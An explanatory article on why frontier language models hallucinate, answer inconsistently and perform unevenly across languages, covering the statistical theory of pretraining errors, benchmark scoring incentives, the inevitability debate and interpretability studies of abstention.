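# Hallucination, Inconsistency and Language Gaps in Frontier Language Models

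## What are the three failures, and how can a capable model have them?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, after which it can answer questions, translate, write software and interpret pictures. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek are chatbots that run on such models. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Even these models produce confident but made-up claims, sometimes fail at tasks they can do, and work less well in some languages than in others.

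An invented fact of this kind is usually called a hallucination. For *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots in November 2025 what the acronym PGGB stands for. ChatGPT, running on GPT-5, answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude Sonnet 4.5 named an investment fund, the "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", whose initials do not match the acronym. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none of them searched the web or said it did not know. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, records that the older Claude Sonnet 4 answered "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau", which does not exist.

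Failures on easy tasks show up most clearly with pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) collects questions that people find easy and models sometimes miss. One shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Models from several companies get these wrong. Yet when one of the stronger models misses a question, it usually gets three close variants right on every try, so a general inability to see steam or name colours doesn't explain these errors well.

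A well-documented example of a language gap dates from April 2023, when George Tambouratzis of the Athena Research Centre in Greece asked ChatGPT in six languages about the Greek cruiser Elli, which a submarine sank on 15 August 1940. In its first answers in English, Greek, French, Italian and Spanish, ChatGPT correctly attributed the sinking to a submarine. In German, it described an attack by aircraft, which the ship survived, and a later sinking at Salamis in October. After a follow-up question, it changed its English answer to a loss by mine. That version of ChatGPT is no longer in use, but language gaps persist, and they do not always favour English. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a question that a model gets wrong when it reasons in English and right when it reasons in Japanese.

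### How a model produces text

A model reads and writes in tokens, units that are often a word or a part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product of many small predictions:

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

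Here each w is a token, and the bar means "given". Developers can also turn an image into a sequence of tokens, so a model can process pictures in the same way. Kalai and colleagues point out that tokens are poorly suited to counting letters, because the model works on chunks of words rather than their letters.

Chatbots usually sample, which means the program draws each next token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities or to a sharpened or flattened version of them. A setting called temperature controls how much they are sharpened or flattened. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 70% and a wrong one 30%. Over many tries, about three answers in ten will start wrong, and every later token in those answers will depend on the wrong start. This is the simplest reason the same question can get different answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum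 and colleagues (2025) asked a model the same question about a person's birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong.

Developers can turn off the randomness and have the program always choose the most likely token. That makes answers far more repeatable but not necessarily better, because if the most likely token is wrong, the program makes the same error every time.

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it assigns high probability to text that people wrote. The penalty for each passage x is −log p̂(x), where p̂ is the model's probability, and the procedure is designed to reduce the average penalty. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 for a token that the model rated at 50% and 4.6 for one that it rated at 1%. The penalty does not depend on whether the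 text is true. A true statement gets a high probability to the extent that the training text makes it predictable. Kalai and colleagues show that the objective pushes a model towards some false statements even when every sentence in the training text is true.

Pretraining also covers languages unequally because some have less text than others. Low-resource languages, such as Kazakh and Mongolian, have little digital text available for training, however many people speak them. *Left Behind* (2026) compares these two with English by asking eight models the same 50 questions, translated by humans. An answer in the wrong language, such as Kyrgyz instead of Kazakh, scores zero for fluency. The amount of text is only part of the problem, since a model may have learned a fact in one language and then be asked about it in another. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) argue in *Large Reasoning Models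 Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* that a difference in script is the main obstacle. Across five models, the chance of a right answer was 12 to 13 percentage points higher when the question was in the same script as the language the fact came from.

A model fresh from pretraining continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers train it further on example conversations, on people's ratings of its answers, or on rewards for solving problems correctly. Many current models also learn at this stage to write out long working before the visible answer. This "reasoning" or "thinking" is more text, produced by the same token-by-token process. Each intermediate result becomes part of the input for what follows, so the model can split a calculation into steps, compare alternatives and sometimes correct a slip. Reasoning does not give the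 model a new source of facts. For that, someone has to connect the model to a search engine or supply documents.

### What counts as a hallucination

Horokh and Rizzo define a hallucination as any false information that a language model outputs, which would include a sum with a wrong digit. Most writers use the term more narrowly, for false claims that are plausible and that the model states with confidence. The narrower definition is more useful because plausibility and confidence make an error hard to spot.

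Hallucinations can be divided into two kinds. A claim can conflict with the facts about the world, as the PGGB answers do, which researchers often call a failure of factuality. A claim can also conflict with a source that the user supplied, or go beyond it, which they call a failure of faithfulness. For example, if a model summarizes a contract with a 30-day notice period and writes "60 days", the summary is unfaithful. A reader needs only the contract to see the error.

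Faithfulness to a source can conflict with factual accuracy. If a company report gives the wrong year for the firm's founding, a summary that repeats the year is faithful to the report but false. The model might instead silently substitute the right year, which it retained from training, making the summary true but unfaithful. Which mistake is worse depends on the job. A lawyer who wants to know what a document contains has no use for a silent correction, while someone reading up on the company would welcome it. A single figure for "hallucination" that mixes the two kinds of error is hard to interpret.

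Both are hard to measure. BLEU and ROUGE, the older automatic scores for machine-written text, count how many words and phrases an output shares with a reference text. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* criticizes them for not capturing factual consistency. A summary of the contract that says 60 instead of 30 shares nearly all its words with a correct one, so it could still score well. The survey adds that no widely accepted measure captures every dimension of the problem.

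Some researchers dislike the word "hallucination". In medicine it means perceiving something that is not there, and a program completing a sentence about a birthday is not perceiving anything. People who make this objection often prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for filling a gap in memory with an invented account without intending to deceive, though that word also comes from human psychology. Another objection is that "hallucination" suggests a breakdown, when the same procedure produces both true and false sentences. This objection seems more serious because it affects what a repair would have to change. The word remains in use, however. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* mentions that Cambridge Dictionary chose it as its word of the year, and Kalai and colleagues keep it in their title, although their theorems deal only with "errors".

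### Abstention and calibration

Instead of making a claim, a model can abstain, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know" or asking for more context. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the same research, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. It also argues that better accuracy will not eliminate them, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. A program that answered "I don't know" to everything would never hallucinate, but nobody would use it.

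To abstain at the right times, a model needs a usable signal of how likely it is to be right. Calibration is how closely a model's stated or implied confidence matches how often it is right. The standard comparison, from the statistician Philip Dawid, is with weather forecasting. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage.

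A well-calibrated model can still be inaccurate, and it can still hallucinate. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but can't tell wet days from dry ones. Now suppose a model has learned what birthdays look like but has no information about one particular person's. If it is well calibrated and doesn't abstain, it spreads the probability almost evenly over the 365 dates. Sampling then picks one, and the user reads a specific date stated as fact, without any sign of the uncertainty in the model's probabilities.

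### Uneven abilities

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing to an official scientific assessment of these systems. Governments commissioned the series at the 2023 summit in Bletchley, England. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each named a representative to its advisory panel, but the experts kept full control of the content. In a passage quoted in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026), the Report describes the performance of leading systems as "jagged", noting that they won gold-medal scores on International Mathematical Olympiad problems but still failed at some seemingly simple tasks. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* lists the Report's examples of these tasks, counting objects and reasoning about physical space, and describes overall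 performance as uneven and unreliable.

The Report also covers agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. According to the quoted passage, agents reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. The Report's press release, published by AAP as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, says they can complete some tasks that would take a person several hours. Most of the difference is probably due to the word "reliably", since the tasks a system can complete on a good attempt are much longer than those it completes on nearly every attempt.

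Those descriptions date from February 2026, and the models' best results have improved a good deal since. By November AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, in a version that the proof-checking language Lean accepts. It had also contributed formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid flow. Kelly and colleagues open their paper on mugs and neon signs with both results. So the failures in this field are not signs of general weakness.

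Models' abilities are "jagged" in the sense that the order of difficulty differs from the human one, and in places is reversed. Difficulty has a rough order for people, so someone who can prove a theorem can be trusted to count cups. When Kelly and colleagues ranked types of question by difficulty, people did worst on mathematical and algorithmic puzzles (76% right) and best on vision (84%), while models went from 98% on the mathematical puzzles down to 83% on vision. (People and models answered overlapping but different sets of questions, so only the order is comparable.) A user who has watched a model do something hard therefore learns little about whether it can do something easy.

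The sources of recent progress may be part of the explanation. The Report attributes gains increasingly to post-training and to extra computing at the time of answering. Rewards are easiest to give when a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and code, and written-out reasoning helps most when a problem can be broken into steps that fit in words. It helps much less with looking at a picture. *Humanity's First Exam* measured how often Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered four related questions correctly on all four tries at each. A higher reasoning setting raised that rate from 55.1% to 97.5% for mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% for vision.

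Models fail some easy tasks repeatedly, not just by chance on one attempt. *HumanSightBench* (2026) is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring) that tests visual perception with 2,876 items. Eight models all failed 461 of these items, or 16%, in each of three runs. For counting items, the share was 61.8%. These figures exclude GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model added later. Astra came first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities the benchmark measures, but it trailed Qwen 3.8 Max, a weaker model overall, at perceiving colour.

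## Why does training lead models to make up facts?

Training text contains many errors, and a model trained to imitate it will repeat some of them. But this does not explain well why three chatbots gave three unrelated expansions of PGGB. Kalai and colleagues, all but one of whom worked at OpenAI, give a more general explanation. They prove that pretraining favours models that produce some false statements, even if the training text contains none. They also argue, on thinner evidence, that these errors survive later training because the popular tests of language models reward a guess over an admission of ignorance.

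### Producing true statements is harder than recognizing them

A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does a model that repeats a random training document word for word, if the documents contain no errors. But such models predict unseen text badly, and pretraining optimizes prediction. So the theorem has to be about models that predict well.

Kalai and colleagues start with a finite set of plausible texts, which excludes gibberish. Each text belongs either to V, the valid texts, or to E, the errors. For hallucination, E contains every text with at least one plausible falsehood, and "I don't know" counts as valid. They assume that training text comes from a probability distribution p that gives errors zero probability. The trained model is another distribution, p̂. Its error rate, err, is the probability that a text sampled from p̂ is in E.

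Kalai and colleagues then introduce a task called "Is-It-Valid", in which a classifier sees one text at a time and labels it valid or erroneous. Half of the test texts come from p, so they are valid, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. Chatbots don't perform this task, but it is useful because researchers already understand why classifiers make mistakes. OpenAI's plain-language account of the work uses pet photos as an illustration. With enough examples, a program can learn to label each photo as a cat or a dog, but it can't learn to label it with the pet's birthday, because nothing in the picture indicates the date.

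Any language model can act as an Is-It-Valid classifier. Compute the probability p̂(x) that the model gives to a text x, and compare it with 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of error texts. If p̂(x) is above that threshold, label the text valid; otherwise label it an error. Let err_iiv be the share of test texts that get the wrong label. Theorem 1 is then:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Roughly, a model whose probabilities do not separate true texts from false ones will produce false ones at about twice its misclassification rate. The term |V|/|E|, the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, is small for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The term δ measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total the training distribution gives them.

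The proof has two cases, texts above the threshold and texts below it. Above it, the classifier's mistakes are the false texts it accepts. Each one makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model produces it with probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice that share. These texts therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the valid texts it rejects. Valid texts make up half of the test, so doubling this part of err_iiv gives the total probability that p assigns to texts below the threshold. The model's total for those texts differs from this by δ. Valid texts contribute little to the model's total, at most |V|/|E|, because there are at most |V| of them and each has probability at most 1/|E|. The rest of the total is the probability of errors. Adding the parts from above and below the threshold gives the theorem.

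An example with made-up numbers shows how close the bound can be to the actual error rate. Suppose a body of text mentions 100 people equally often, and the training sample includes the birthdays of 80 of them. A calibrated model gives each of the 80 true statements a probability of 1%. It spreads the remaining 20% evenly over the 20 × 365 possible statements about the other 20 people, so each gets 1/36,500. There are 36,400 false statements, which sets the threshold at 1/36,400. Since 1/36,500 is below that, the classifier rejects every statement about those 20 people. Twenty of the rejected statements are true and make up 10% of the test, so the classifier's error rate is 10%. Doubling that and subtracting 100/36,400 gives a minimum error rate of 19.7% for the model. Its actual error rate is 19.9%, because one guess in 365 is right by luck.

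### Why pretraining leads to calibration

The theorem sets a meaningful minimum error rate only when δ is small. If 5% of the training text consists of "I don't know" answers, the model that always says "I don't know" gives them a probability of 100%, so δ is 0.95 and the minimum error rate falls to zero. A model that never errs is therefore possible, but it must be badly calibrated if it faces facts it cannot classify.

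Pretraining works against such miscalibration. Suppose a model gives the texts above the threshold a total probability of 60%, but their total probability under p is 50%. Scaling all of those probabilities down by a common factor would reduce the average penalty, −log p̂(x). Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the size of the slope of the average penalty as that factor changes. The slope is zero where the average penalty is lowest, so any model flexible enough to make this one adjustment should end pretraining with a small δ.

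This is a weak form of calibration, since even a model that gave every text the same probability would have a δ of zero. There is also some direct evidence for the assumption in OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4, which the preprint by Kalai and colleagues reproduces. The pretrained model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning. The charts support the assumption but don't prove it, because choosing among four options is a much narrower task than writing free text.

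### The singleton rate

Theorem 1 gives a figure only once we know how often the classifier must fail. For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues use a method devised by Alan Turing and published by the statistician I. J. Good in 1953. It estimates the "missing mass", the probability that the next item drawn from a source has not appeared before. The estimate is the share of the sample made up of items that appeared exactly once.

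If we set aside a random item from a sample and treat it as the next draw, it is new relative to the others only if it appeared once in the whole sample. For example, if a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies and 50 of them are the only one of their species in the catch, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 5%.

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) applied this estimate to language models. They distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic ones. An arbitrary fact, such as a woman having eaten a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday, can't be worked out from a rule, and nearly all the sentences of this kind that one could make up are false. Real examples still help a model learn that "sandwich" often follows "tuna". A model can get systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, right by learning a rule, and Kalai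 and Vempala found no statistical reason for it to hallucinate about them.

The newer version by Kalai and colleagues adds questions and abstentions, which the original lacked. Each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a set of options, and the answer to one question gives no clue to any other. A question is a singleton if it appears with an answer exactly once in the N training examples. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N. According to Theorem 3, with a probability of at least 99%:

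err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The central step, in the supplement by Kalai and colleagues, deals with questions that the training data never answers. Since training cannot depend on those answers, we can treat them as if they were picked after training. The classifier's expected error rate on these questions is then one half, whatever labels it gives to the possible answers. Theorem 1 doubles this rate, which gives the whole missing mass, and the singleton rate estimates that mass.

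If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The figure is approximate because correction terms lower the guaranteed minimum. The term for the number of wrong dates lowers it by half a percentage point. The term with N lowers it by another half a point for a billion training examples, but by 12 points for a million, which would bring it below 8%. Much of that reduction comes from cautious steps in the proof. With a million examples, the singleton rate is within about one point of the missing mass, so 20% is a reasonable estimate, though not always a strict guarantee.

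A model can memorize a birthday that it saw only once, so the singletons are not necessarily the facts it gets wrong. The singleton rate matters because it indicates how many other birthdays are missing from the training data altogether. The percentages count mentions rather than people, so a celebrity counts many more times than someone with a single obituary.

Country capitals, by contrast, appear many times in the training data, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the theorem sets no minimum error rate for them. In practice, models rarely get capitals or Einstein's birthday wrong.

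The bound is also nearly tight. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated procedure that memorizes every answer in the training data and guesses evenly on the rest. Its error rate is almost exactly the singleton rate, so a much higher error rate is not statistically inevitable.

### Errors from a poor model of the task

A classifier can also fail when a pattern exists but the classifier can't represent it well. A straight line, for example, can't separate the inside of a circle from the outside. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s and predicted each word from only the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should end in "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" should end in "his mind". A trigram model uses only "out of" in both cases, so it gives both sentences the same probabilities for the next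 word. If the two sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trained on.

Letter counting is a more recent example. For their preprint, Kalai and colleagues asked several chatbots in May 2025 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The correct answer is 1, but in ten trials DeepSeek-V3 answered either 2 or 3. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better, with answers as high as 6 and 7. The model may receive the word as four tokens (D, EEP, SEE and K) rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. If the two DeepSeek models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, V3's errors did not come from a lack of information.

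A single theorem covers both kinds of error, but they need different remedies. More training text would not have helped the trigram model, and reasoning step by step does not give a model a birthday that was never in its training text.

### Why later training leaves the problem in place

The theorem applies to models that have only been pretrained. Santosh Vempala, who developed the theory with Kalai and colleagues, said in a December 2025 talk that later training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. It could teach a model to say "I don't know" whenever its chance of being right is low, but this would worsen its calibration in the sense of Theorem 1.

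Kalai and colleagues argue that this has not happened because of how tests are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If a model has a probability q of being right, guessing earns q points on average and abstaining earns zero. Guessing therefore scores better on average whenever q is above zero, even if q is 1/365. Developers use these scores to choose training data and methods and to decide which models to release, so the process selects for guessing.

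Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show this effect. Kalai and colleagues tested two small OpenAI models on it without web search. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on the other 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, despite making almost four times as many errors. GPT-5-mini ranks higher if the scoring deducts more than about 0.08 of a point for each wrong answer.

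To see how common this kind of scoring is, they looked at ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards, as these stood around June 2025.

| How the benchmark grades answers | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | None |
| Multiple choice or exact match | BIG-Bench Hard | None |
| Equivalence to a reference answer | Omni-MATH, MATH (level 5) | None |
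| Multiple choice or equivalence | Humanity's Last Exam | None |
| A program checks whether the text follows instructions | IFEval | None |
| Software tests check a code change | SWE-bench | None |
| A language model gives a mark from 1 to 10 | WildBench | Partial |

Even WildBench may favour bluffing. Under its grading instructions, answers that do not help the user, which would probably include "I don't know", score 3 or 4, while a fair answer that contains hallucinations can score 5 or 6. Several of the other benchmarks also use a language model as the grader, and such graders sometimes mark a long wrong answer as correct.

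The survey shows convincingly what the tests rewarded, at least in mid-2025. It is less clear how much of the hallucination in current chatbots comes from those rewards, because none of the paper's experiments compares the same model trained under two scoring systems. GPT-5-mini is something of a counterexample, since OpenAI released it even though it abstained on most SimpleQA questions and the leaderboards still gave no credit for abstaining. Developers can evidently resist pressure from the leaderboards when they want to. Some now use other scores as well. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. They propose stating the penalty in each question, and tried this on four frontier models.

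### Testing the theory of pretraining errors

Some of the theorem's assumptions are unrealistic, but more realistic ones should lead to more errors. The theorem assumes that training text contains no falsehoods. Real training text does contain them, and a model can reproduce them in addition to making the errors that the theorem predicts. The theorem also assumes that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training examples. Kalai and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic, but they expect even more errors when it doesn't hold.

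The assumption that facts are arbitrary is more open to doubt, because one real fact is often a clue to another. A surname suggests a nationality, and a job title suggests a degree. A model that learns such patterns can do better than a random guess about a person it has never read about, so its error rate can fall below the singleton rate. The assumption fits birthdays well because they are nearly random, but it fits employers and home towns less well. Kalai and Vempala allow for some of these connections, as long as no single unseen fact is much more probable than the average one.

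*Innovation*, a theoretical paper from May 2026, points out that Kalai and Vempala's framework defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. *Innovation* thus shows that the framework concerns departures from the source. These are the same as falsehoods only if the source contains every relevant truth and no errors.

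Invented references are the hardest errors to explain with the singleton rate. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so article titles normally appear on personal pages, in CVs and in several indexes, and their singleton rate should be low. Yet made-up references were among the most notorious errors of early chatbots. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which he completed in 2001. Each chatbot gave a different wrong title and a different university, and the dates they gave were 2002, 2005 and 2007.

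This is consistent with the theorem, which sets only a minimum, but something else must cause these errors. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity, since a model must store much more than article titles in the same set of numbers. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) develops a similar idea for a simpler task, where a program with limited memory must say whether an item belongs to a stored set. When memory is short, the most efficient solution gives some non-members the same high confidence as real members. Small trained networks showed the same qualitative pattern. If this carries over to language models, a model could confidently invent a reference even if every real one appeared many times in its training data.

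Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the predicted link between singletons, calibration and errors. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They set the singleton rate by changing how often records repeated. As the rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the models' generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

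The hallucination rate rises with the singleton rate, as predicted, but the slope is only about a half. This is compatible with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration rose too. The exact relationship varied so much between types of model and data that Miao and Kearns used the bound only as a qualitative guide. A count of singletons therefore can't be expected to give a chatbot's hallucination rate.

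They also changed calibration while holding the singleton rate fixed. They fine-tuned four older language models, each with fewer than a billion parameters, on invented biographies. For T5-small, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training, which made the model overconfident about those examples. The hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%, and accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. This supports the theory's claim that worse calibration can mean fewer false statements.

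The result was weaker for two versions of GPT-2, which are closer in general design to current chatbots. Repeating examples late in training made them hallucinate more, and repeating them early reduced hallucination by only 8–10%. The experiments also covered only film records and biographies. The paper was not fully independent of the theory either. Miao and Kearns thank Kalai and Vempala for discussions, and the paper's listed reviewers have the same initials and institutions as those two.

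### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and Vempala (2023) cautioned against taking their result to mean that hallucination is inevitable. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) claimed that it is in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, using a different kind of mathematics. They define a "formal world" in which every question has exactly one correct answer, given by a function f that a computer could calculate. A model hallucinates if, however much it is trained, its answer to at least one question differs from f's.

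The proof uses a diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. The models in an endless list are the rows of a table, and the possible questions are its columns. The proof constructs f so that its answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, its answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on down the diagonal. Every model in the list is then wrong about at least one question. If f's answer to each question also differs from those of all the earlier models in the list, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

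The mathematics is sound, but it has little bearing on chatbots. The proof constructs f specifically so that the models get it wrong, and it does not show that birthdays or article titles behave like f. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not account for hallucinations on problems within a model's computational abilities, and recalling a birthday is surely one of those. They also say that their main theorem does not apply to a model that gets extra information from a database or search engine. Their formal definition would count "I don't know" as a wrong answer, but they accept in their discussion that a model that never answers never hallucinates.

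Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, question whether errors on infinitely many inputs matter. They prove a slightly stronger version of the inevitability result, but also prove that enough good training data and a suitable algorithm can make the probability of a hallucination as small as one likes. Both results can hold because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. For example, there are infinitely many questions longer than a million words, but the chance that a user will ask one is close to zero. However, "enough" may be far more data than anyone could collect, so the proof does not show that hallucination will disappear.

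Kalai and colleagues answer the claim that hallucination is inevitable with an example: a calculator connected to a database of questions and answers, which says "I don't know" to anything that neither can handle. This system would correctly give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it would never hallucinate, but it would be useless for most of what people ask. They also cite theoretical work on the general trade-off, by Kleinberg and Mullainathan among others. It shows that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

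A developer can avoid hallucination by having the model decline some questions, and how many it has to decline depends on how well it can identify which of its answers are likely to be right. More knowledge does not always make this easier. OpenAI's account of the work by Kalai and colleagues gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can answer "I don't know", but a model with some knowledge of it has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

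## What happens inside a model when it answers without knowing?

The statistical argument explains why a trained model will make some errors, but not what the model computes when it gives a birthday it never learned. To study that, researchers record the intermediate numbers the model computes before producing its next token. A model processes text in a stack of layers, and at each layer every token has a list of numbers called its hidden state. In Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B, each hidden state contains 2,304 numbers. Attention heads in each layer copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block then processes each token's list separately.

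Researchers have two main tools for reading hidden states. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from a hidden state, such as whether the answer will be right. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Many of these patterns, called features, match a recognizable concept.

A successful probe shows only a correlation. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) points out that an answer's length and form and the difficulty of the problem also predict errors, so a probe can score well by detecting only these. Altering the hidden state is a stronger test. Researchers strengthen or remove a feature and let the model finish its computation. If the answer changes, and random changes of the same size don't have this effect, the output depends on that feature.

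### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for signs that a model recognizes a name. They tested Gemma 2 on basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature is active on LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". Another is active on the non-existent player Wilson Brown, "20 Angry Men" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

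They then asked the chat version of the model 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the unfamiliar-name feature, the model declined to answer almost every time. When they removed the feature's direction from the model's weights, it declined much less often. Strengthening the familiar-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but in one example it led the model to make up an answer about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

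The unfamiliar-name feature works partly through the attention heads that retrieve facts about a name. Strengthening the feature makes these heads attend less to the name, even if it is famous. The autoencoders were trained on the model before post-training, so post-training seems to have used a signal that pretraining had already produced.

The experiment doesn't show how much the feature matters in normal use, because the added signal was about twice the size of the hidden state. A model can also recognize a name without knowing a particular fact about it.

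### A refusal that familiarity switches off

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described how familiarity might control refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They traced which features raised or lowered the probability of the next token. When the model continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When they posed this as a user's question, it apologized and said it had no definitive record of such a person.

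In this account, the model declines to answer by default. A group of "can't answer" features is active whenever a user asks a question, and unfamiliar names make it more active. Features for familiar people and topics suppress this group, which is why the model answers "Basketball" when asked what sport Michael Jordan played.

The researchers tested this by changing the strength of features inside the model as it answered both questions. When they strengthened the familiarity features, the model named a seemingly random sport for Batkin, such as chess. When they weakened those features, it sometimes answered the Jordan question with a word like "Hypothetical". However, activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question, which fit the explanation less well.

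A hallucination can then occur when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the requested fact is missing. The researchers asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. The familiarity features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough produced a refusal. This could plausibly explain some invented references, which the singleton rate explains poorly.

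These were case studies of individual prompts, with no success rates, so we can't tell from them how many hallucinations arise this way. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, which the researchers took as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

### Why a model answers despite the warning signs

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied the decision to answer or abstain in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They mixed answerable questions with questions that have no definite answer, questions about a passage that does not contain the answer, and multi-step questions with a necessary document removed.

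Just before the model writes its first token, every possible token has a score, which the model converts into a probability. Nguyen and colleagues define a margin, Δ:

Δ = (highest score of a token that starts an answer) − (highest score of a token that starts an abstention)

If Δ is zero or more, the rule predicts that the model will answer. The rule matched what the models did in 97.6% of cases.

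Δ tended to be lower for unanswerable questions. AUROC measures this difference as the probability that a random answerable question has a higher Δ than a random unanswerable one, where 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation. The average AUROC was 0.81, so Δ did reflect answerability to some extent. The models were still about to answer 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

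To find the components responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable valve to every attention head and feed-forward block. They trained the valves to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, first with pressure to open all the valves and then with pressure to close them. Components whose valves stayed closed despite the pressure to open promote abstention, and those whose valves stayed open despite the pressure to close promote answering. Together they form the "commit-abstain circuit", which is typically about 5% of a model's components.

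The components that promote answering tend to come in earlier layers than those that promote abstaining. On unanswerable questions, the push towards an answer builds up over the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model ends up abstaining. Later components then push towards abstaining, but often too weakly to prevent an answer.

With the abstention components amplified by up to three times, the models answered 19.7% of unanswerable questions, down from 29.6%, but they also declined 41.5% of answerable ones, up from 32.0%. They became more cautious without becoming much better at telling the two kinds of question apart. Removing the components labelled as promoting answering unexpectedly switched 31.7% of cases from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% from answering to abstaining, so their role is evidently more complex than the label suggests.

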